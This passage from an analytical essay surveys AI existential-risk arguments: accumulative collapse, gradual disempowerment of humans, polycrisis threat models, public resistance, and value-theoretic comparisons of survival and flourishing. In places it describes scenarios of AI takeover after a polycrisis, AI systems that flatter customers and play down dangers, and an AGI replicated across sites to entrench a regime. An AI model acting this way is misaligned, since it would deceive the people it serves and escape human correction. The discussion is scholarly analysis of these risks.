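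- The *decisive hypothesis* is that superintelligence could cause an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential.
- The *accumulative hypothesis* is that smaller disruptions could build up and gradually weaken society's resilience, until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

She compares the second to climate change, in which no single emission of greenhouse gas makes much difference. To explain how small harms could end in disaster, she uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complicated whole affect one another. It follows a disturbance through four steps:

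1. *Perturbation.* Something goes wrong in one place, such as a bug in one AI model.
2. *Spread.* The problem reaches whatever depends on that model, much as one trading error can set off a chain of automated trades.
3. *Cascade.* The effects amplify one another. One AI system builds on another's mistake, or a failed power station overloads its neighbours.
4. *Threshold.* A small further disturbance abruptly changes the whole system, as slightly more pressure can shatter a glass.

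In the decisive hypothesis, the trouble starts with a single AI whose influence spreads to nearly everything, and each resource it gains makes it better at gaining more. An example is Bostrom's hypothetical superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. In the accumulative hypothesis, many less powerful systems disrupt particular parts of the economy, politics and defence. These disruptions combine and reinforce one another, and society gradually loses its ability to correct them.

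The accumulative hypothesis requires harms from AI to outpace repairs. As a made-up example, suppose a society can survive shocks up to size 100, and each year harms from AI reduce this limit by 5 while repairs restore 3. After 25 years the limit is 50, so a cyberattack of size 60, which the society could have survived at the start, would destroy it. If repairs instead restored 5 a year, the society could survive the same attack at any time.

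Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a "perfect storm" in 2040, when damage has far outpaced repair. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Household devices give criminals a way into homes and national infrastructure, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs. Surveillance has spread to democracies and made people afraid to speak freely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and a basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to pay for it. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

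An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Blackouts bring down markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation make it hard to restore order. Other AI systems fail in the chaos, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, all without any single AI system having tried to take over the world.

Several of these harms have real precedents. Kasirzadeh points out that Greece and Poland, both democracies, have used spyware against politicians or activists. Her scenario is also a good reason not to separate "ethical" and "existential" worries about AI too sharply, because on the accumulative path, harms such as manipulation and discrimination help make the final shock fatal. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about existential risk, had said his concerns were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did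 not think were as existentially serious.

The argument is weakest in its last step, which is to show that a collapse would be permanent. Earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more closely connected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 showed. That can explain why a collapse would be global, but not why it would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that it isn't enough to show widespread damage to institutions. One must also show why the survivors could never rebuild, and even a very long failure to recover doesn't prove that they can't.

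### Why institutions might stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues' argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't require a collapse. It can work even if the economy booms throughout, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in these roles.
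3. Competition pushes companies, governments and producers of culture to use the substitute, and those that refuse lose ground to those that don't.
4. Institutions can then succeed whether or not people do well.
5. People find it harder to use one institution to correct another, because all of them need people less.
6. Eventually people can no longer regain the influence they have lost.

Work gives people bargaining power as well as an income. A general strike can halt most of a country's economy if people do 70% of the work, but it might have little noticeable effect if they do 2%.

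A government that gets its revenue from workers also has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future government funded by AI taxes to a state funded by oil. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples, and claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent a good deal of their oil money on their citizens while giving them little say in government. Both countries are closer to the comfortable future than to a humanitarian disaster.

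Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. The oil comparison suggests that a government can still serve people it doesn't need for revenue, if strong institutions are in place first. This supports the position paper's main recommendation to tax AI before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens.

People could also lose control of culture, though this is less obvious. An ideology that left its followers unable to work or raise children used to put them at a disadvantage, and it often died out with them. If AI does the work, a society with such an ideology could still be rich and powerful. AI could also produce most of the films, news and conversation that shape what people believe.

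Losses of human control in one area can then cause losses in another. Suppose a large company replaces its staff with AI. It now pays more of the country's tax and has more money for lobbying, so the government relaxes the rules that protect jobs. AI-produced media present human judgement as slow and unreliable, which makes it easier for the next company to do the same. The replaced workers have less money for campaigning and can no longer strike.

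Gradual loss of control could start before AI fully replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects different values from those people would express alone, important work could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs. The study adds that deferring to an AI is not necessarily a problem.

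*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people who lose their wages can still own things. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if they do, people can tax those wages at more than 50%. People would also remain the main customers for culture, and would presumably copy those whose choices made them flourish. The heads of the leading states and AI companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to agree on a response. The essay therefore predicts that power will end up with a small number of people. If alignment is solved, it estimates that the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than either this concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

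This is a strong objection to the claim that *all* humans would lose power, but it offers most people little reassurance. Ownership also protects people only while courts and police enforce it and while owners understand what their AI systems are doing with their property. In Christiano's scenario, investors have almost no control despite owning a great deal.

The essay then gives a more convincing version of the argument, in which AI is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. Customers choose AI systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers, and companies compete to supply them. People who insist on the truth use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. The essay says this probably wouldn't last, since people would have millions of AI systems working on the alignment problem. But if customers prefer flattery, there might be no demand for a solution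 even if the systems found one.

### A polycrisis

Harms of the kind that lead to collapse in the perfect storm can also lead to a permanent loss of power. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, starts by assuming that no single group dominates the world, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI has a limitless appetite for resources. His model makes three claims:

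- AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment and greater inequality.
- These harms will interact, so their total effect will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects.
- The result will be, or will lead to, an existential catastrophe.

Bales supports the second claim by arguing that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest. Constant emergencies use up money and attention, as Covid-19 did in Britain's health service. Rich people can pay for private hospitals and guarded homes, so those with the most power to fix the problems may feel them least. Disinformation makes it hard to agree on what the problems are.

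If two harms each do 10 units of damage when society deals with them properly, they do 20 together. If each also halves society's ability to limit the other, and this doubles the other's damage, the total rises to 40, even though neither harm has become more severe at its source.

Bales describes three main ways this could become an existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries could gain extreme power and keep it. People could hand over so many decisions that competing AI systems shape the world with nobody in charge. Or AI systems could take over, which would be easier if people had already given them a great deal of power and could no longer organise a response. An AI too weak to conquer today's world might therefore succeed after a polycrisis.

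One harm could also reduce the risk of others. Bales acknowledges in a note that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other dangers. He leaves such effects aside because he wants to explore how things could go badly wrong, much as NASA studies how a mission could fail. This is a reasonable way to find dangers, but it cannot show how likely they are.

### Speed and end state

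The perfect storm is a slow catastrophe that takes years to develop and ends in the deadly future or something like it. Gradual disempowerment can end in the comfortable future, which is a transformation. The difference matters for AI as well as for people. A permanent blackout would probably stop most AI systems, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account they become steadily more important. A collapse might even interrupt gradual disempowerment, though it would do terrible harm.

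Chin treats the two as one risk, which obscures this difference. His definition of gradual loss of control closely follows Kasirzadeh's account of a build-up to a triggering event, but his flowchart follows the shift to an AI-dominated economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The flowchart ends with people unable to afford basic necessities, which is only one possible outcome of gradual disempowerment.

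The table sorts the main scenarios by speed and end state. Its first three rows are the endpoints that Sienicki and Sienicki use, and the fourth is an addition.

| End state | Sudden | Slow build-up, then a sudden break | Gradual throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | A superintelligence uses the whole planet to make paperclips | The bang, if the machines go on to kill the survivors | Gradual disempowerment, if people lose the means to live |
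| Irreversible collapse of civilisation | An AI-designed pandemic from which the survivors never rebuild | The perfect storm | An economy run by AI slowly stops supplying people, who cannot restart their own |
| Permanent disempowerment of everyone | One AI seizes control and keeps people alive | The bang, or an AI takeover after a polycrisis | The whimper and most versions of gradual disempowerment |
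| Permanent rule by a few people | A coup carried out by AI soldiers | A dictator takes over during a polycrisis | The owners of AI slowly gain everybody else's power |

Baum's gradual multi-system takeover would probably start in the last column and end in collapse or extinction, depending on whether anybody survived.

Some scenarios appear more than once because their authors leave the ending open or because others disagree about it. For example, Zvi Mowshowitz expects in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that competing AI systems will take an increasing share of real resources until no humans are left. A commenter on Kulveit's follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), warned that "gradual" would make most readers imagine many decades, when the process might take a few years or even months.

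Sienicki and Sienicki describe any future state by three separate measures: whether humans survive, how much civilisation can do, and how much meaningful influence people have. To have influence, people need practical ways to challenge decisions, change the goals and replace the systems, but they don't need to supervise every decision. A society could delegate nearly all its work to AI and still be in control if it could take the work back. A society that had lost its influence for fifty years would not yet have reached the endpoint if it still had a realistic way to regain that influence.

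The endpoints can overlap, so the chance of at least one occurring may be less than the sum of their probabilities. If each of three endpoints has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 10% if they always occur together and 30% if no two ever do.

The last row of the table is hard to classify under this scheme because a dictator who rules the world through obedient AI is a human with plenty of influence. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their measure leaves open how influence is shared among people, so anyone who uses it to judge a dictatorship must first decide whether one person's control counts as humanity's.

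### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out what people would do about them. He mainly criticizes the accumulative hypothesis and gradual disempowerment. He objects that the feedback in both always makes things worse, with little room for feedback that slows the process, such as protests, strikes, new laws or a change in public opinion. In the earlier example with invented numbers, this would be like holding repairs at 3 a year even as the damage became obvious to everyone.

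Jedlička expects AI to divide people, as industrialisation did. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Industrialisation also gave rise to Marxism and the movements against it, which shaped twentieth-century politics. With AI, people whose jobs depend on AI companies might form one bloc, and those who have lost work or independence another. Attachment to AI companions could increase support for AI, but people who feel their freedom is under threat often fight to regain it.

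He also expects different countries to take different paths. The European Union has strong rules for markets and workers, China's Communist Party closely controls the economy, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. He therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely.

His most original idea is the "social singularity", a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect superhuman AI. Expectations can bring about the expected event, as when a bank fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. They can also prevent it. If enough people believe that a technological singularity is coming, they may organise to stop it, so the social upheaval would come before the technology and might happen instead of it.

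Jedlička is right that these scenarios include too little about conflict, but they don't omit it as completely as he claims. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and describes citizens who resist surveillance, after which their governments watch them even more closely. Christiano expected populist demands for reform. He also thought some states might seriously restrain AI but would then fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues considered revolution but thought an AI-assisted security force would probably prevent it.

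People may resist, but resistance depends on the powers they are losing. A strike works if employers need workers. A revolution often depends on soldiers who refuse to shoot, and automated soldiers might not refuse. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment*, adds that people also lose skills. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarises his argument as a chain in which people are less efficient than AI, so they delegate more, lose the abilities they no longer use, and find it increasingly hard to resist.

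The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Suppose people do 90% of the work today and their share falls by 5 percentage points a year. If most of them become alarmed after four years, they still do 70% of the work, and their strikes can force governments to act. If they become alarmed after sixteen years, they do only 10%. Rising prosperity could delay the alarm, because few people join a revolt while they are getting richer. Mass unemployment would probably bring it forward.

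*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is optimistic about the timing because a gradual problem, unlike a sudden takeover, gives people warning. They can study it as it develops and could use powerful AI to help solve it. Kulveit's follow-up essay gives a reason for doubt, what he calls a "shell game", in which specialists in one part of society often assume that another part will deal with the problem. An economist might expect the state to redistribute income, while a political scientist assumes that people's economic power will keep the state accountable. Each may be relying on a safeguard that the other knows is failing.

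In the discussion of that essay, one commenter asks why modern economies support so many people who don't work, if institutions look after only those they need. One answer is that workers care about relatives and friends who can't work, but this protection might weaken if hardly any humans were workers. Another commenter gives an example that points the other way. In Belarus, large protests followed a disputed presidential election, but the ruler stayed in power even though he still needed human police and the protesters still had jobs.

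Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval. He also warns that societies' past success at correcting themselves is no guarantee against AI that is cleverer than people.

Resistance that prevents the outcome in one row of the table could even cause the disaster in another. A violent conflict between supporters and opponents of AI might stop gradual disempowerment, but it might also be the final shock in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Sabotaging data centres could do enormous harm once hospitals and power grids depend on them. The kind of resistance therefore matters as well as the amount. For example, a law that keeps people in charge of certain decisions is much less risky than a civil war over AI.

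### Signs of resistance and dependence in 2025 and 2026

People have started to resist AI well before it has replaced most of them, which is the clearest evidence for Jedlička's argument. He cites hunger strikes against developing the most advanced AI, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and union action over AI in the creative industries. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the textile workers were. He accepts that the protests are still too small to stop AI from spreading.

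Some of the strongest reactions have come from companies and governments. Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown in response to both what AI had already done and what it might soon do. Jedlička has this kind of anticipation in mind, but he reserves "social singularity" for reactions powerful enough to change AI's course. The US government came closer to this when it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, since that changed who could use them. But the suspension didn't give ordinary people any more influence over the technology.

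President Trump's refusal to support the slowdown is better evidence for the other side. Christiano expected countries that slow down to fall behind, and a government that fears this has a reason not to slow down at all. AI companies may not help much either. Kulveit's essay argues that engaging deeply with gradual disempowerment isn't in their interest. They were founded to address the technical dangers of AGI, and it is unclear how much they could do about an economy that no longer needs people.

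There are also early signs that AI can take over roles that once seemed reserved for humans. Jedlička describes a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with home robots that couldn't talk. The robots comforted the children during separations from their mothers. This is evidence about attachment, not political power, and a comforting robot may be good for a lonely child. But it makes it harder to assume that people will always prefer human company, or that everyone will side with humans in a dispute about AI.

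The economy still needs people, and the economists in the previous section assume in their forecasts that human work will remain important for decades. Workers can still strike, and governments still depend heavily on taxing them. The central prediction of gradual disempowerment is that institutions will neglect people once they no longer need them, so it has hardly been tested.

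## Comparing survival with the quality of the future, 2023 to 2026

A world authority that controlled every AI laboratory might prevent an AI takeover, but it might also become a dictatorship that nobody could remove. Deciding whether to create one means weighing the chance of extinction against the chance that civilisation survives in a worse form. The curves in the 2019 paper were little help with this because Baum and colleagues had left the vertical axis unlabelled. Philosophers and economists have since put value or wellbeing on that axis, which lets them compare actions.

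### The area under the curve

Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, draws a curve of humanity's value at each moment, $v(t)$, from the present ($t=0$) to humanity's end ($t=\tau$). The total value of the future is the area under it:

$$V = \int_0^{\tau} v(t)\,dt = \bar{v}\,\tau$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average value per year. If the future lasts a million years and is worth 8 units a year on average, its total value is 8 million.

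Ord has to assume that people can add value up, at least roughly, and that each part of it belongs to a particular time. Many ethical views fit these assumptions, including some that value art or knowledge as well as happiness. A view that ranks futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live does not fit, because no single year makes a separate contribution to that average. The area also leaves out moral rules that have nothing to do with value. Unlike most economists, Ord gives a benefit in a million years the same weight as one today.

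Nobody knows the shape of the real curve, so Ord studies four simple changes whose effects depend on only a few of its features. This table uses an invented example in which the future lasts a million years and humanity's value per year is 1 now ($v_0$), 8 on average and 10 at the end ($v_\tau$).

| Change | What happens to the curve | Value added | Scales with | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
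| Advancement | It moves earlier by $\delta t$ years | $(v_\tau - v_0)\,\delta t$ | Height | One year earlier adds 9 |
| Speed-up | Humanity moves along it $\gamma$ times as fast | $(v_\tau - \bar{v})(1 - 1/\gamma)\,\tau$ | Height and length | Going 1% faster adds about 19,800 |
| Gain | It rises by a fixed amount $\delta v$ | $\delta v\,\tau$ | Length | An extra 0.01 a year adds 10,000 |
| Enhancement | Its height is $\gamma$ times as great | $(\gamma - 1)\,\bar{v}\,\tau$ | Height and length | Being 1% higher adds 80,000 |

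An advancement adds so little because, however long the future lasts, humanity only exchanges one year at today's level for one at the final level. In the 2019 result about delay under a size limit, humanity makes the reverse exchange.

Reducing existential risk works like an enhancement. If the chance of survival rises from 80% to 81%, the expected value of the future rises by 1.25%. Ord calculates that, for a million-year future, advancing all progress by a year is worth roughly as much as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve, since advancing progress by a year might take all the effort everyone alive could make in a year.

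Speed-ups, gains and enhancements have to be permanent, but most real improvements would have happened later anyway. People invented farming independently in at least five places, so the first farmers probably made later history happen sooner without changing its long-run speed, much as Edison did in Beckstead's example. Extinction meets the requirement because nobody can undo it. An improvement in humanity's values meets it only if something stops later generations from changing those values again or from reaching them on their own.

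### When progress brings the end closer

The table's figures for advancements and speed-ups apply if humanity ends on a fixed date. They change completely if progress also makes that end come sooner.

Suppose that humanity has four years left, worth 5, 6, 7 and 8, for a total of 26. If all progress arrives a year early and the end date stays the same, the four years are worth 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the total rises to 30. If the end also comes a year early, only the years worth 6, 7 and 8 remain, and the total falls to 21. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer. A speed-up does even more damage if it also brings the end forward. In the million-year example, going 1% faster would then lose about 79,000 units instead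 of adding 19,800.

Progress could hasten humanity's end through nuclear war, exhausted resources or a technology that kills everyone soon after its discovery, while the death of the Sun and an asteroid impact have fixed dates. If advanced AI is such a technology, reaching every stage of progress a year sooner also brings extinction a year sooner, so humanity simply loses a year.

Ord argues that historians' evidence that progress has improved people's lives can't settle whether more of it now would be good, because that evidence doesn't show what will eventually end humanity. He explicitly denies that he is arguing progress is bad. Economists tend to miss the problem because they often model a future that never ends, where there is always later progress to bring forward.

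An advancement could also protect humanity from some dangers, for instance by bringing forward defences against natural disasters. But natural disasters pose only a small risk of extinction, and progress seems to have created larger risks than it has removed. A more promising approach is to speed up some kinds of progress relative to others. For AI, that could mean putting more effort into ways to control powerful systems before making them more powerful.

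### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that people have focused too much on reducing existential risk and too little on improving the future if humanity survives. He approximates the expected value of the future as the product of two factors, *Surviving* and *Flourishing*. *Surviving* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a fraction of the best future it could feasibly achieve.

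For illustration, MacAskill puts Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, figures close to his own views. The future is then worth

$$0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$$

or 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10. Tripling Flourishing to 30% would raise it to 0.24. Even an increase in Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating every risk to survival. If people could solve either problem completely, perfect Flourishing would add 0.72 and certain survival only 0.02, a ratio of 36 to 1.

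The ratio depends heavily on the starting figures. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell give a ratio of 1.9 with Surviving at 65% and Flourishing at 50%, and 9,801 with Surviving at 99% and Flourishing at 1%. The result reverses for someone who thinks a surviving civilisation would almost certainly do very well. With Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 90%, the risk to survival is the bigger problem by a factor of about two.

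The comfortable future is hard to classify in this scheme. MacAskill gives permanent disempowerment as an example of failing to survive. But under the exact definition that he and Trammell use, humanity fails to survive only if the future is stuck within 0.1 percentage points of zero value. If the comfortable future were worth 5% of the best one, humanity would have survived but flourished poorly. Preventing gradual disempowerment could therefore count as improving either survival or flourishing, depending on how good a life without influence can be.

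MacAskill and Trammell also point out that a world that needs rescuing is probably in poor shape in other ways. They imagine that we are equally likely to live in either of two worlds:

| | Risk of existential catastrophe | Flourishing if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run world | 2% | 19% |
| Badly run world | 38% | 1% |

On average, the risk is 20% and Flourishing is 10%, the same as in MacAskill's example. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance they are in the badly run world, so the expected Flourishing of the future they save is only 1.9%. Eliminating the risk in both worlds would therefore add 0.0038 to the value of the future, about a fifth of the 0.02 in the simple calculation.

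The chance of survival and the quality of the future could also be negatively correlated. If a given amount of computing power can support far more intelligence than we now think, AI takeover may be more likely, but a future that avoids it could also be much better. MacAskill and Trammell find this argument less convincing but admit that it is debatable.

All these figures describe the size of the two problems, but a big problem may be one nobody can do much about. MacAskill and Trammell say that if their case fails, it probably fails here. Most people want to stay alive, so governments may spend heavily on survival once they recognise the danger. By standard US valuations of a life, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of everyone in the country dying. Hardly anyone has as strong an interest in how people will use distant stars. A single country can also stockpile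 protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but rules on the rights of AI systems or the ownership of space may need a worldwide agreement.

Work on Flourishing also might not produce results before superintelligence arrives, since the fields of AI safety and AI governance took many years to build. MacAskill and Trammell think such work looks better if AGI is at least three years away. Their case for doing *some* of this work is good, since few people do any, but the 36-to-1 ratio is very little help in deciding how to divide the next million dollars.

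### Existential impact and trajectory impact

Many actions affect both survival and quality. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) contains a formula for separating the two effects. Let $P_x$ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes action $x$, and $K_x$ the expected value of the future if they take it and no catastrophe happens. $P_b$ and $K_b$ are the same quantities for a baseline in which that person does nothing useful. If a future after an existential catastrophe is worth zero, the action changes the expected value by

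$$\Delta EV = P_xK_x - P_bK_b$$

Adding and subtracting $P_xK_b$ splits this into two parts:

$$\Delta EV = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

The first part, *existential impact*, comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second, *trajectory impact*, comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. In MacAskill's example, making survival certain has an existential impact of 0.02 and no trajectory impact, while tripling Flourishing has a trajectory impact of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ and no existential impact.

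Forethought applies the formula to a choice about world government. Small terrorist groups have gained weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce that risk to zero, but it would also permanently reduce moral and cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable. If the future without the government is worth 1 as long as nobody destroys it, the change is

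$$(1 - 0.99)\times 1 + 1 \times (0.95 - 1) = 0.01 - 0.05 = -0.04$$

The government does more harm than good, although it removes the risk of extinction. If that risk had been above 5%, creating the government would have been the better choice.

The example challenges Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, which he called "Maxipok" (for the probability of an "OK outcome"). Anyone who followed the rule here would create the government. A 5% loss is much too small to be an existential catastrophe, so the rule gives it no weight.

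The example shows that safety and the quality of the future can conflict, and that people who look only at existential risk would not notice the conflict. It can't show that an actual world government would be a mistake, because the 5% is an assumption and nobody knows how to measure the value of moral diversity that precisely.

### Are most futures either excellent or worthless?

As with Beckstead's trajectories, Bostrom's rule leaves out little if nearly every possible future is either close to worthless or close to the best. Dichotomy is Forethought's name for the claim that this holds whatever people do. If it is true, a world government can only change the odds between an excellent future and a worthless one, so it can't make the future 5% worse. Bostrom accepted that existential risk is a less useful concept if the value of likely futures varies continuously.

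One argument for Dichotomy draws on Bostrom's suggestion that many civilisations that start out good enough would gradually approach the best possible course. Great wealth might help, because people soon run out of ways to spend money on themselves. Someone who owned a galaxy and cared even slightly about doing good might devote almost all of it to that.

Forethought replies that some selfish desires have no natural limit. People might go on collecting star systems or competing to be the richest forever. Those who want to do good may also be wrong about what is good, and might fill their galaxies with temples to their god. An immortal dictator could learn what is right and not care, or avoid any argument that might change their mind.

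Another argument is that value has an upper limit, and that most surviving civilisations would come close to it. If 100 billion happy people lived free from war and nearly all unnecessary suffering, few of us would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better, which suggests that this future is already near the limit. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Some bad futures could then be enormously worse than others, and making one less terrible could be extremely valuable even if it did nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe.

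Dichotomy could also be true if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than nearly all others. A civilisation that missed it would be almost worthless by comparison, however pleasant it seemed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one preliminary survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure does too. Forethought remains agnostic, which seems right because people's memories of happiness are poor evidence about the best experiences any mind could have.

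Forethought's strongest objection applies even if one use of resources is vastly better than the rest. Different groups may control different parts of space. If groups that pursue the best use control 30% of the resources and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% of the best one. Dichotomy rules out intermediate values like this, which would change gradually with each group's share. A defender of Bostrom's rule would have to argue that one group will control nearly everything, or that nearly all groups will come to hold similar values.

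Uncertainty about Dichotomy is another reason not to rely on it. Someone who gives it a 50% chance, and otherwise thinks the future's possible values are spread smoothly, should still consider intermediate futures fairly likely. They could ignore those futures only if much more were at stake when Dichotomy is true. Forethought warns that such arguments soon lead people to base every decision on whichever theory involves the largest numbers.

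### Lock-in or wash-out

Another defence of Bostrom's rule is that only an existential catastrophe has lasting effects. Dictators die, constitutions change and religions split, so any improvement to values or institutions may "wash out" over millions of years. In that case the world government in the example would make a few centuries worse and then disappear, rather than make the whole future 5% worse.

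Most of the reply depends on lock-in. In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was very uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Society can keep changing after a lock-in, as long as the range of possible long-run outcomes has become much smaller.

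AGI could make this possible. Suppose that the most powerful government in the world wants its constitution to last for ever. MacAskill describes how it might go about it:

1. Build an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution.
2. Give that AGI control of the country, or design all military and police robots to obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
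4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same goal.

The last step is like asking James Madison what he meant by a clause in the US Constitution. Human institutions can't do this because their founders die and successors reinterpret the rules.

Rulers might also stop dying. If Stalin could have copied his mind into a computer, every member of the government, police and army could have been a copy of him. A later regime might design its citizens, biological or digital, to support it sincerely, so it would not need to spy on them. Even without a dictatorship, parents and companies that could choose the values of new minds might preserve whatever moral views were common at the time.

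Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could make its advantage permanent by seizing resources in space. The solar system has perhaps a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, so whoever seized it could outgrow everyone else without fighting. Stars beyond the solar system may be much easier to defend than to attack because of the distances involved, so their first owners might keep them indefinitely.

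The long record of human upheaval is weaker evidence against a permanently settled future than it first appears. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. Death, rebellion, foreign rivals and new inventions have kept societies changing, but advanced technology might remove all of these sources of change.

But nobody can carry out the first step in the list yet. It requires an AGI that reliably keeps a complicated goal, and current alignment methods are far from producing one. If they don't improve, a government that tried to lock in its constitution might instead lock in the goals of a misaligned AI. That would still be a lock-in, but preventing it would be ordinary work on AI takeover, which Bostrom's rule already covers.

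*Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* makes a more basic objection. It accepts that events this century could have very persistent effects, but argues that MacAskill has not shown that anyone can predict whether those effects will be good. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 20 or 80, so its expected value is 50. Locking in one of these outcomes at random doesn't change the expected value. Raising the chance of the better outcome to 55% increases it to 53, but to do that, someone first has to know which outcome is better.

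Some futures are fairly easy to compare. A permanent dictatorship run by copies of Stalin would be worse than a permanent democracy. It is much harder to say how to divide up the stars, or which legal rights digital minds should have. MacAskill partly avoids this problem by suggesting that people aim for a state in which many futures remain open and people make big decisions carefully, rather than commit to any particular vision of an ideal society. Forethought likewise suggests postponing irreversible decisions, for example with treaties that expire unless countries renew them and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space.

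The wash-out argument also fits badly with long-term worries about AI takeover, because anyone who expects an AI's civilisation to be worse than ours in the long run already accepts that some changes to civilisation's course can last.

MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through events other than extinction and AI takeover. The figure is his personal judgement of how much of the future will be settled, and it doesn't measure how much of that anyone can deliberately improve.

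### How economists weigh growth against extinction

In the world-government example, people accept a lower quality of life in return for safety. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers the opposite trade, in which people accept some risk of extinction in return for being richer if they survive. He starts with what people already pay for safety. Typical US estimates value a year of life at about $250,000, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption.

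Suppose that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. (Jones made up the 1%.) Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

$$\delta \times v(c) \le g$$

where $\delta$ is the yearly risk, $g$ is the growth rate, and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. At present the left side is $1\% \times 6 = 6\%$, which is less than 10%, so people should start using the AI. If the risk were 2%, the left side would be 12% and they should never start.

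As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In the 1% case, they should therefore stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. People should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a 33% risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, which would make them 57% richer and carry a 4% risk.

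Jones also considers a single gamble in which adopting AI brings an immediate risk of extinction, followed by better lives if humanity survives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
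| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

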